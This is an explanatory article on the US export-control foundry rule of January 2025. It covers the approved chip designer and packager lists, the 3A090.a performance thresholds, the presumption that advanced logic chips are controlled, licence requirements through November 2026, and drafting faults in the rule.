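# The approved chip designer and packager lists in US export controls

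## Why a foundry cannot easily tell what chip it is making

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export regulations, created the approved designer list and the approved packager list in January 2025. US rules restrict exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, but the companies that manufacture and ship chips for others often cannot tell on their own whether a particular chip is powerful enough to be restricted. Since January 2025 they have had to assume that an advanced logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) is a restricted AI chip. The lists name companies whose statements about a chip can overcome that assumption, but being listed does not license a company to sell restricted chips.

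The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), or the "foundry rule," created the lists. The rule is hard to understand without knowing roughly how chips are made and who knows what at each stage.

### From designer to packager

Most advanced chips pass through two or three companies. A designer such as Nvidia or Qualcomm draws up the circuit but usually owns no factory. It sends a foundry a layout file, which describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry builds many copies of the circuit, called dies, on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, by repeated photolithography, etching and deposition. ArentFox Schiff's law firm note *BIS Implements Additional Due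 Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* lists these steps in explaining the rule's term for a foundry, "front-end fabricator". A packager then mounts one or more dies on a base, wires them together, encloses them and tests the finished product.

Only the designer has all the information about a chip. It knows how many arithmetic units the chip contains, how fast they will run, how many dies will share a package and what the product is for. The foundry knows its own manufacturing process, the size of the die and the number of wafers in the order. It also has the layout file, which it needs to make the chip, but it cannot easily work out the chip's performance from that file. The packager can see the physical assembly, including any memory beside the processor, but it receives finished dies that other companies designed and made.

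Some foundries package chips themselves, as TSMC does for many customers, so one company follows the chip from wafer to finished part. In other cases the dies go to a packager the customer chose, and the foundry may never learn what happened to them.

This works well enough when designers are honest, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes BIS's concern that some had misrepresented both the performance and the intended use of their chips. A foundry that ships dies across a border is an exporter and must classify them correctly, so it faces the consequences of a designer's misrepresentation.

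### What counts as a 3A090.a chip

The export regulations give each kind of controlled item a classification number. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090.a, and the test is arithmetic. It starts from total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 reflects that each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

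The other quantity is performance density: total processing performance divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. (Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in almost all advanced logic chips, count towards the area.) A chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds in either of two cases:

- its total processing performance is 4,800 or more;
- its total processing performance is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

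The density test covers smaller chips that pack a lot of computing into little silicon, because a buyer could match a larger chip by using several of them. Chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 are exempt if they were not designed or marketed for data centers, which keeps ordinary consumer products out of the category.

Nvidia rates its A100, an AI chip from 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so the MacTOPS value is half of it, 156. Total processing performance is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result (2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992). The die measures 826 square millimetres, so the performance density is about 6.04, and the A100 would also qualify on the density test.

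The foundry can measure only one input to this calculation, the area of the die. The peak rate depends on how many multipliers the circuit contains and the clock speed the designer intends for them, and a wafer order need not include either figure.

### How US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Even if a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Asia never enters the United States, US law applies to it through a foreign direct product rule. Under the version for advanced chips, a foreign-made item is subject to US export rules if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It is also subject to them if the plant that made it, or any equipment essential to production, is such a product. This includes testing equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, producing advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, and reaching the control thresholds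 without them is extremely hard. In practice, the leading foundries therefore cannot avoid the rule.

Whether a chip subject to US rules needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will receive it. The regulations sort countries into groups for this purpose. Group A:1 consists of most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate controls on arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Group A:5 consists of close US partners, to which exporters can send many controlled goods without an individual licence. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

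The list of destinations that require a licence has changed several times. The October 2022 controls on these chips applied to China. A year later BIS extended them to most countries in Group D:5 and in two other groups, D:1 (national security concerns) and D:4 (missile technology concerns). It also extended the foreign direct product rule to shipments anywhere in the world for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in, for example, Dubai or Dublin, provided the exporter knows who owns it.

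The latest revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion (chips being passed on to someone not allowed to have them). Shipments there to companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. The same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing plan that BIS never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two parts survive. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies to every destination, and BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception, which covers shipments to private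 companies that are located outside Macau and the D:5 countries and that develop, make or store such chips.

Since its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered, case by case, licence applications to send China chips up to roughly the class of Nvidia's H200. But an exporter has to know that a chip is controlled before it can apply for a licence.

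### Red Flag 19

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to help foundries by adding to the "red flags" in the export regulations, a list of circumstances in which an exporter must make further inquiries before it ships. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added several, and number 19 was for foundries. It applied when a foundry making advanced chips knew that the customer had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country and that the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. This memory consists of stacked memory dies right next to the processor, and the most powerful AI chips rely on it to keep their arithmetic units supplied with data. The A100 has high-bandwidth memory and about 54 billion transistors.

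A foundry in that position had to treat the chip as probably controlled until it established otherwise, for instance by getting more information from the customer. If it could not, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a licence.

BIS wanted a warning sign to rest on facts that a foundry already knew or could easily find out, and that strongly indicated a controlled chip. In 2023 it thought Red Flag 19 met both requirements, though it invited suggestions for something better. The guidance also explained how to count transistors. A foundry could multiply the area of the die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. This may overstate the count, so the foundry could rely on a result below 50 billion. For close cases it could run standard design software on the layout file. If several dies were going into one package, it had to count only the transistors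 on the dies it was making itself.

That last allowance left an obvious loophole, and so did the headquarters condition. As the regulation was written, a Chinese buyer ordering through a front company in a third country did not trigger Red Flag 19 unless the foundry knew who was behind the order.

In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an AI accelerator from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and found a die that TSMC had made. Press reports linked the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. The following month the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips to Chinese customers.

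The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the foundry rule in January 2025. At the same time, it added 14 entries in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List, the US register of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* quotes a passage in which BIS gave the risk of diversion to Huawei as one of its reasons. Adding names to the list deals with known offenders but does little about shell companies that nobody has heard of yet. BIS wrote in the foundry rule that it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

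In the rule, BIS also explains why it no longer thought Red Flag 19 was enough. The most basic problem was that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can reach the 3A090 thresholds. BIS gives no example, but Nvidia's L4, a small data center chip, is one. It has about 36 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, so it lacks both of the features in Red Flag 19. Its peak rate on 8-bit numbers is about 242 trillion operations per second (leaving out a shortcut for sparse data that doubles the advertised figure), which gives a total processing performance of about 1,936. Its die is about 294 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.6, which is high enough for 3A090.a to cover it. Red Flag 19 therefore did not help a foundry check what a customer said about a chip like this.

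Packaging made it even harder for a foundry to tell what chip it was making. A customer could order a die just under the transistor limit and hire a packager to build it into a product over the performance threshold. The density test makes this easier because combining identical dies raises total performance without lowering density. Suppose a die has a total processing performance of 1,000 and an area of 160 square millimetres. Its density is 6.25, above the limit, but its performance is well short of 1,600, so it is not a 3A090.a chip. If two of these dies go in one package, the performance doubles to 2,000 while the density stays at 6.25. The package now meets both thresholds, but a foundry that ships bare dies does not see the packaging step.

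Keeping the chip in-house through packaging and testing does not fully solve the problem either. BIS understood that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's confidential information, including the design file. This undercuts the 2023 guidance, which had recommended using that file in close cases. BIS added that performance is hard to judge from a design file. A foundry allowed to examine the file might therefore be able to count the transistors without knowing how fast the chip would run.

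The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the controls should rest on facts a manufacturer can check. It chose the node, which is the generation of manufacturing process, and the transistor count of the finished package. A foundry knows the node because the process is its own. BIS described the transistor count as "verifiable through communication between foundry and OSAT", where an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company is a packager. Neither fact measures performance. A 16-nanometer process can produce a network switch as readily as an AI accelerator, and the transistor count is reliable only if the packager tells the truth. The foundry rule therefore uses the node to decide which chips are suspect, and lets companies that BIS trusts clear them.

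## The presumption and the ways to overcome it

Under Red Flag 19, a foundry had to make inquiries only when an order fitted a short description. Under the foundry rule, foundries and packagers must instead treat every advanced logic chip they ship as a controlled AI chip until they hold a particular kind of evidence that it is not. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this requirement in Note 1 to 3A090.a, the control list entry for the most powerful AI chips. The note took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

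BIS sometimes imposes a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with TSMC in November 2024. The new rule did not apply to chips that BIS had exempted from such a requirement during the previous twelve months.

### Who must presume, and about which chips

Only foundries and packagers have to make the presumption, and only when they export a covered chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country. A foundry in Taiwan makes a transfer even when it hands dies to a packager in the same industrial park.

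A designer that receives its finished chips and sends them on to a customer still classifies them by their actual performance. The same chip can therefore count as controlled when the foundry ships it and as uncontrolled when the designer later does. The difference makes some sense because foundries and packagers are the companies that a dishonest customer has to deceive.

The note covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, and logic chips with non-planar transistors at any node. To define the node, BIS refers to a figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry planning document. This gives companies a fixed reference, since node names are partly marketing. The note doesn't cover memory chips, but it sets no minimum size or performance for logic chips, so it covers phone processors, network switches and car electronics as well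 as AI accelerators.

A foundry must presume that such a chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds and is designed or marketed for data centers. The second presumption matters because less powerful chips with other uses are exempt. For more powerful chips with other uses, such as top gaming cards, exporters can use two licence exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized. A foundry cannot use the exemption or either exception while the presumption stands.

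Computers and electronic assemblies that contain AI chips have their own classifications, and the presumption does not apply to them. BIS expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry ships chips to a designer or packager.

### A statement of performance from the designer

The simplest way to overcome the presumption is with a datasheet that gives the chip's total processing performance and performance density. The foundry or packager may rely on the datasheet, or on any other attestation with the same content, if the figures put the chip outside 3A090.a.

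The datasheet must come from either an approved designer, which BIS has vetted and listed by name, or an authorized designer, an unlisted company that qualifies mainly through its headquarters and ownership. The note also requires the attestation, although one passage in the preamble, the explanation BIS printed ahead of the rule, reads as though the designer's status were enough.

A designer's attestation has no transistor limit, so a datasheet can overcome the presumption even for a very large chip if the chip does little of the arithmetic that AI needs. The attestation still counts whichever packager the designer chooses.

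### A transistor count from the foundry or packager

When the designer has neither status, the foundry cannot use a statement of performance, and the evidence has to be the estimated total transistor count for all covered logic dies in the finished package.

The foundry can attest to the count if it packages the chip at a site outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that a foundry that does the packaging knows what is in the package and does not have to rely on its customer. Otherwise, an approved packager can package the chip and attest to the count. BIS had vetted these companies and judged that they would report accurately. The note does not restrict where an approved packager's plant is located.

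Before the foundry ships bare dies to an approved packager, it needs the packager's attestation, so the packager has to attest to a package it has not yet assembled.

The count must be below these limits:

| Shipment completed in | Any package | Package without high-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no raised limit stated |
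| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

High-bandwidth memory matters only for the limits above 30 billion transistors, which exclude any package that contains it. BIS gave no reason for raising the limits, but ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation, so more of them would exceed a fixed limit every year.

The transistor limit that applies depends on when the exporter completes the shipment. Suppose a designer without approved or authorized status orders a chip in autumn 2026 that has 33 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. Nobody can use the transistor count to overcome the presumption if the shipment is completed in December 2026, but the foundry or an approved packager can if it is completed in January 2027.

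### What an attestation does and does not settle

Outside these routes, a foundry or packager may not rely on what the customer or anyone else in the transaction tells it about the chip's classification. This is the main change from the earlier system, in which a foundry or packager could accept what the customer said unless something looked wrong.

A chip whose real performance is above the thresholds remains a 3A090.a chip even after the presumption is overcome. BIS described each route as a way of making the customer's own performance claim more credible. That description fits the transistor count best, because the count does not measure performance. In BIS's judgment, a chip under the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, which makes the customer's figures credible enough to act on.

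A chip can overcome the presumption and still need a licence under the neighbouring category, 3A090.b, which covers somewhat weaker data center chips. Suppose a data center chip has a total processing performance of 3,000 and a performance density of 4. An accurate datasheet shows that it is not in 3A090.a, because its performance is below 4,800 and its density is below 5.92. However, it falls within 3A090.b, so exporters need a licence to send it to China and some other countries.

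The two lists determine whose attestations can overcome the presumption, but being listed does not permit a company to sell controlled chips. Nvidia is an approved designer, but it cannot truthfully attest that its leading data center processors fall below the thresholds, so it needs a licence to sell them to a customer in China, as an unlisted company would.

### Three orders

Some invented orders show how the note works. In each, TSMC is the foundry for a covered logic chip, so it must start by presuming that the chip is controlled.

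A network switch chip from Broadcom has 60 billion transistors, twice the basic limit, but few multipliers and a total processing performance of 200. Because Broadcom is an approved designer, it can overcome the presumption by sending TSMC a datasheet, and TSMC can then ship the dies to whichever packager Broadcom has chosen. If Broadcom instead ordered an AI accelerator with a performance of 10,000, an accurate datasheet would confirm the presumption, and TSMC would have to treat the chip as controlled. The November 2026 rule changed neither outcome, since it narrowed the routes for overcoming the presumption only for designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

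**A camera processor from a German start-up.** The chip is for cars and has 12 billion transistors. The company is not on the list, but it has German headquarters and German owners, and it agrees to supply the information that TSMC must report to BIS. That makes it an authorized designer, and its datasheet is enough. (From the end of 2026 it must also have applied to join the approved list.)

If the start-up refuses to supply the information, TSMC cannot use the start-up's datasheet, but it can package the chip itself and attest that the transistor count is below 30 billion, or get the same attestation from an approved packager. Neither option would be available for a later chip with 45 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule does not affect this case either, because it reduced the routes for designers in places where AI chips need a licence, and Germany is not one of them. The rule would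 matter if the start-up had a Chinese parent, since the narrowed routes depend on the headquarters of the designer's ultimate parent as well as the designer's location, according to Morrison Foerster.

A company in Shanghai might design a driver-assistance chip with 20 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. The company can be neither approved nor authorized, because its headquarters are in a D:5 country, so TSMC cannot rely on its datasheet. Under the January 2025 text, the company could still have the chip packaged by ASE, a Taiwanese firm on the approved packager list, and ASE could attest to the transistor count. That would overcome the presumption, and TSMC could ship the chip without a 3A090.a licence, provided the company was not on the Entity List and no other control applied.

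The November 2026 rule changed this last outcome. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported that the US government had sharply cut back the "fast track" through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The Shanghai company can no longer count on ASE's attestation. An unlisted designer in Singapore or Malaysia has a similar problem, since AI chips now need a licence there too.

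### Where an uncleared chip needs a licence

If nobody can overcome the presumption, the foundry or packager must follow every licence requirement that applies to 3A090.a chips. Those requirements depend on where the chip is going, and BIS has changed them more than once since it wrote the note. In January 2025 BIS expected the foundry rule to produce 375 additional licence applications a year.

At first, exporters needed a licence to send a 3A090.a chip to any country, with exceptions for destinations and buyers that BIS considered safe. BIS (2025) had set this requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which it issued days before the foundry rule. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls,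 New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Foundries and packagers had no such grace period. In a correction published in February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips under the presumption had needed a licence for every destination since 31 January. For 3A090.a chips not covered by the note, the older licence requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 still applied. As a result, for a few months a foundry in Taiwan needed a licence or an exception to send an uncleared die to a packager in Japan, while Nvidia could send a finished AI accelerator to a Japanese customer without either.

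According to Morrison Foerster, BIS said in May 2025, just before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would draw up a new system. It did not yet remove the rule from the regulations. BIS had said nothing against the foundry rule, which had its own start date. But the worldwide licence requirement that made the presumption apply so widely came from the AI Diffusion Rule. On a cautious reading, a foundry still needed a licence to send an uncleared chip to Japan, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule that imposed the requirement.

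The AI Diffusion Rule had written some of BIS's earlier guidance into the regulations, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity after May 2025 about whether those parts were still valid. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (Wise, 2026), BIS settled one question on 31 May 2026, when its guidance confirmed that the November 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country still applied wherever those companies were located.

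The November 2026 rule formally removed the worldwide licence requirement. Exporters now need a licence to send 3A090.a chips to the destinations covered before the AI Diffusion Rule, to the five countries added in November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries in consultation with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

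Under a separate control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for any destination if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12,000,000, or about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips. This changed BIS's position. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and repeated that view in 2014.

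The removal of the worldwide requirement makes the presumption milder for foundries in some places. A foundry can again ship an uncleared die from Taiwan to an ordinary Japanese packager without a licence, as long as no Chinese company is the recipient and the foundry knows of no forbidden data center use. If the packager is in Malaysia, the foundry needs a licence unless the exclusion for US companies or a licence exception applies. The list of new countries is short, but it matters to foundries because it includes Malaysia and Singapore, which both have large packaging industries.

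An application to ship an uncleared chip to China is unlikely to succeed. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 covers only commercially available chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A foundry that cannot establish how fast a chip runs will struggle to show that the chip meets those limits. A custom die made for one Chinese designer may also not count as commercially available.

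### Why two licence exceptions depended on the designer

A licence exception allows an exporter to ship a controlled item without applying for a licence if the shipment meets set conditions. The foundry rule changed two of these exceptions. The first, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which BIS had just created in the AI Diffusion Rule, covered shipments to companies located and headquartered in partner countries on a short list. The second, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), was for private companies that develop, make or store advanced chips outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

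The Bureau of Industry and Security amended both so that a 3A090.a chip qualified only if an approved or authorized designer had designed it. It put the same condition on certain AI chips that the regulations classify by their encryption functions.

Without this condition, ACM would have largely cancelled the presumption. A shell company could have ordered dies from TSMC and asked it to deliver them to a private packager in Taiwan. TSMC could not have overcome the presumption, so it would have had to treat the chip as 3A090.a. But ACM would have let TSMC deliver the dies without a licence, because the packager is a private company that makes chips and is located outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The shell company could then have collected the finished product from the packager. With the condition, the exception depends on who designed the chip, so TSMC cannot use it for a customer that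 BIS has no reason to trust.

BIS wanted the government to vet designers before they could benefit, instead of relying on foundries alone to detect diversion. It has not vetted authorized designers this way, so it justified including them by arguing that their home countries belong to international export control arrangements or otherwise have an incentive to ensure compliance, and that companies there are less likely to misstate what their chips can do. Foundries would also send BIS regular reports about these designers.

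The exceptions are the only provisions under which a designer's approved status helps with chips that really are controlled. Nvidia cannot use a datasheet to free its leading AI processors from the controls, but because it is an approved designer, TSMC can use ACM to send the dies to an eligible packager. ACM covers only developing, making and storing chips, so a data center operator cannot use it to run them.

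AIA was broader because it let companies in the partner countries receive chips for use as well as for manufacture. It made sense only alongside a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS removed that requirement in November 2026, it also removed several of the AI Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions. ACM is the only one Morrison Foerster reports it kept. Ordinary shipments to AIA's partner countries no longer need an exception. ACM has become more useful in one respect, because a foundry sending controlled dies to a packager in Malaysia or Singapore now needs either a licence or some basis for shipping without one.

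### Drafting faults

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made several mistakes in the January 2025 text. The most conspicuous was in the licence table for 3A090, which applied the worldwide requirement to the "entire entry, except 3A090.a" and so left out the chips it was supposed to cover. BIS changed this to "3A090.a" with effect from 11 February 2025. Another section of the regulations had stated the requirement correctly, so an exporter who relied on the table alone would have had a weak case.

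The same correction reprinted all of Note 1 without fixing the gap in the transistor limits. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the note raises the limit to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", but it gives no figure for 2028. On a literal reading, the limit drops back to 30 billion for that year. An approved packager could then clear a chip with 33 billion transistors in December 2027, would have to refuse it in January 2028, and could clear it again a year later. BIS can hardly have intended this. The limit otherwise rises in two-year steps, which suggests that the 35 billion limit was meant to cover 2028 too, but an exporter who acted on that guess would be taking a risk.

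Paragraph d of the note contains another error. It is supposed to restate which chips a foundry must presume to be controlled when it has no acceptable attestation. In the preamble, BIS described these as chips for packages with a transistor count "exceeding" the limit, but paragraph d uses the word "below". Read alone, it would make a foundry presume that chips for packages below the limit are controlled, and would leave out chips for packages above it unless nobody could confirm the transistor count. The error probably has little practical effect, because the opening sentence of Note 1 already applies the presumption to every covered logic chip, whatever its size, and the earlier paragraphs set out how to overcome it.

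The note has two smaller slips that could confuse a literal reader. Paragraph d mentions attestations of performance from approved designers but omits those from authorized designers, which are accepted elsewhere in the note. The note also places the approved designer list in a supplement to "this part" of the regulations, meaning Part 774, but the list is in Part 740.

In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) replaced one date, 13 April 2026, with 31 December 2026. It changed nothing else, so the note still lacked a limit for 2028 and still contained the word "below". BIS made larger changes to the presumption in November 2026. Its summary of that rule describes a reduction in the ways to overcome the presumption but mentions no correction of either fault, so the amended note may still contain them.

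## Which companies and countries qualify

The foundry rule named 33 approved designers and 24 approved packagers when it took effect in January 2025. Intel and IBM are on both lists, so the total is 55 companies. An unlisted packager has to apply to be added. An unlisted designer can also apply, or it can claim authorized status if its headquarters and owners are in qualifying countries.

Neither list had changed by June 2025. BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* (2025) still listed the original designers, and BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) still listed the original packagers. 이 counted 24 approved packagers on 17 November 2026. The designer list may have grown since June 2025, as BIS expected more names in 2026.

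### The approved designers

All the companies in this table are American unless it gives another country.

| Main business | Approved designers |
|---|---|
| Chips | AMD, Analog Devices, Broadcom, Cerebras, Infineon (Germany), Intel, Marvell, MediaTek (Taiwan), Micron, Nvidia, NXP (Netherlands), Qualcomm, Realtek (Taiwan), Texas Instruments |
| Computers, devices and network equipment | Apple, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Nokia (Finland), Sony (Japan), Western Digital |
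| Internet and cloud services | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft |
| Aerospace and defence | BAE Systems, Inc., Boeing, Honeywell, L3Harris, Raytheon |
| Other | Block (payments), Mitsubishi Group (Japan, conglomerate), Tesla (cars) |

Twenty-six entries are American, counting BAE Systems, Inc., the US arm of a British defence group. Taiwan and Japan have two each, and Germany, Finland and the Netherlands have one each.

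Fewer than half of the companies sell chips as their main business. Many of the others design chips for their own products and hire a foundry to make them. Apple designs the processors in its phones and laptops, Tesla designs the driving computers in its cars, and Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators for their data centers. Boeing and the defense contractors use custom chips in aircraft, radar and satellites.

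Block looks the most out of place because it owns the payment services Square and Cash App, but it also designs chips for mining bitcoin. Mining chips use very recent manufacturing processes, so a foundry has to presume that they are AI chips, even though they repeat one fixed calculation and cannot train a neural network. Micron and Western Digital mostly sell memory and storage, which the presumption does not cover, but their products also need controllers, which are logic chips.

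BIS lists only names and does not state whether an entry covers a company's subsidiaries. It was also inconsistent about which part of a corporate group it named. "Raytheon Company" is one business within the larger group RTX, while "Mitsubishi Group" is a family of separate companies with no common parent, including a bank as well as electronics and heavy industry firms. A foundry with a datasheet from Mitsubishi Electric has to decide whether that company counts. Corporate changes also make the list unclear. Western Digital spun off its flash memory business as Sandisk in February 2025, and four months later the list still named only Western Digital.

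Some large chip designers are not on the approved designer list. Samsung designs phone processors but is approved only as a packager. The list includes Nokia but not its Swedish rival Ericsson, and Infineon and NXP but not STMicroelectronics, another big European maker of car chips. A company's absence doesn't mean that BIS rejected it. The missing companies can claim authorized status, which had much the same effect on the presumption in 2025 and 2026 but requires more reporting and now has a time limit.

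### The approved packagers

Packaging is concentrated in East Asia, and so is the second list.

| Headquarters or main operations | Approved packagers |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | Ardentec, ASE, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Powertech, Raytek, Sigurd, TSMC, UMC |
| South Korea | Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, Samsung, SFA Semicon, Steco |
| United States | Amkor, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, QP Technologies |
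| One each | Fabrinet (Thailand), HT Micron (Brazil), KESM (Malaysia), Shinko Electric (Japan) |

The companies vary greatly in size. ASE and Amkor are the world's two largest independent packagers, while QP Technologies is a small Californian firm that handles prototypes and short production runs. Some companies, such as Ardentec and KESM, mainly test chips.

Five of the listed companies (GlobalFoundries, Intel, Samsung, TSMC and UMC) are foundries. A foundry can already attest to the transistor count of a chip that it both makes and packages, provided it packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Being on the list removes that location limit and also lets the company attest to chips that it packages but another foundry made. Intel, for example, has an assembly and test plant in Chengdu, in western China. As a foundry, Intel could not clear a chip that it packaged there. As an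 approved packager it apparently could, if its listing covers the Chinese subsidiary that runs the plant.

Three approved packagers come from countries that BIS now regards as risky. AI chips going to Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence since November 2026, yet KESM, Fabrinet and HT Micron were on the approved list that month. BIS can distrust a destination and still trust a particular company there. But a cooperative packager in Malaysia would be useful to anyone hoping to move chips through the country, so whether these three listings are safe depends heavily on how well BIS vets companies.

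JCET, one of the world's largest packagers, is the best-known company missing from the lists. It is ineligible because it is Chinese. Its subsidiary STATS ChipPAC is also ineligible, even though it is headquartered in Singapore. King Yuan Electronics, a major Taiwanese test company, was also not listed in June 2025, and the eligibility rules do not explain why.

### How BIS chose the first names

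The agencies on the End-User Review Committee selected the companies on the original lists. No company could apply beforehand, because the rule that published the lists also created the application procedure. The committee includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes other agencies, and it also decides which companies go on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that, for both lists, the agencies considered each company's licensing history, any damaging information about it, such as doubts about who owned it, and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion. They also considered where it had its headquarters and main operations, how many and what kind of chips it traded, and whether it had a "longstanding history of advanced IC purchases". That last factor favours incumbents and explains much of the designer list, which consists largely of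 established foundry customers. Cerebras, founded in the mid-2010s, is among the youngest companies on that list.

To build the packager list, BIS surveyed the market for companies that were already packaging or testing covered logic chips and had their headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS and the other export control agencies then vetted each company, using public sources and other information the government had. BIS has not published the results for individual companies or said how many it considered but left off the list.

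A company that applies today must sign undertakings, including one to admit US inspectors. The rule mentions no such undertakings from the original 55, and says only that BIS would contact them to ensure they continued to comply.

### Who can apply, and with what

BIS's *§ 748.16 Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved “OSAT” companies list* (2025) sets two conditions for eligibility. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent may be headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and the company must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so.

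BIS justified the first condition by saying that companies under Chinese control could face heavy pressure to mislead a foundry in order to get restricted chips made. The condition therefore applies regardless of a company's own record. For example, a Singaporean designer can apply if its owners are Singaporean but not if its parent company is Chinese. The second condition excludes firms that have nothing to attest to, though a start-up that has not yet produced anything can meet it by having "credible plans".

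The preamble to the foundry rule describes a narrower group, limited to designers that plan to produce at least one 3A090.a chip and packagers that plan to handle such chips for approved designers. Taken literally, this would exclude a company that makes only phone processors, even though such a company can truthfully attest that its chips are below the thresholds. The regulation contains no such limit, and it takes precedence over the preamble. An applicant that plans no AI chips would still be wise to ask BIS first.

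An application takes the form of a request for an advisory opinion, the procedure by which companies normally ask BIS how the export rules apply to them. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* (2025) sets out the contents:

- every name the company trades under and the physical address of every site;
- its structure, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with government or military organizations;
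- the covered logic chips it expects to design, assemble, test or package, with their export classification, performance and intended uses;
- a description of how it will keep the required records;
- a signed certification, from someone with power to bind the company, that it will comply with the listing rules;
- an acknowledgement that diverting chips is prohibited, and consent to on-site reviews by US officials.

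Eligibility depends only on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, but the application must also describe the company's ownership more broadly. A Chinese fund with a fifth of the shares would not normally be the ultimate parent, so the company could apply, but the committee could count the stake against the application.

The list of chips may be the most useful part for BIS because it gives officials a performance figure for each product before the designer has used its status to clear anything. They can later compare that figure with a datasheet or the chip itself. These requirements were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*, an unofficial online copy.

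### How the committee decides

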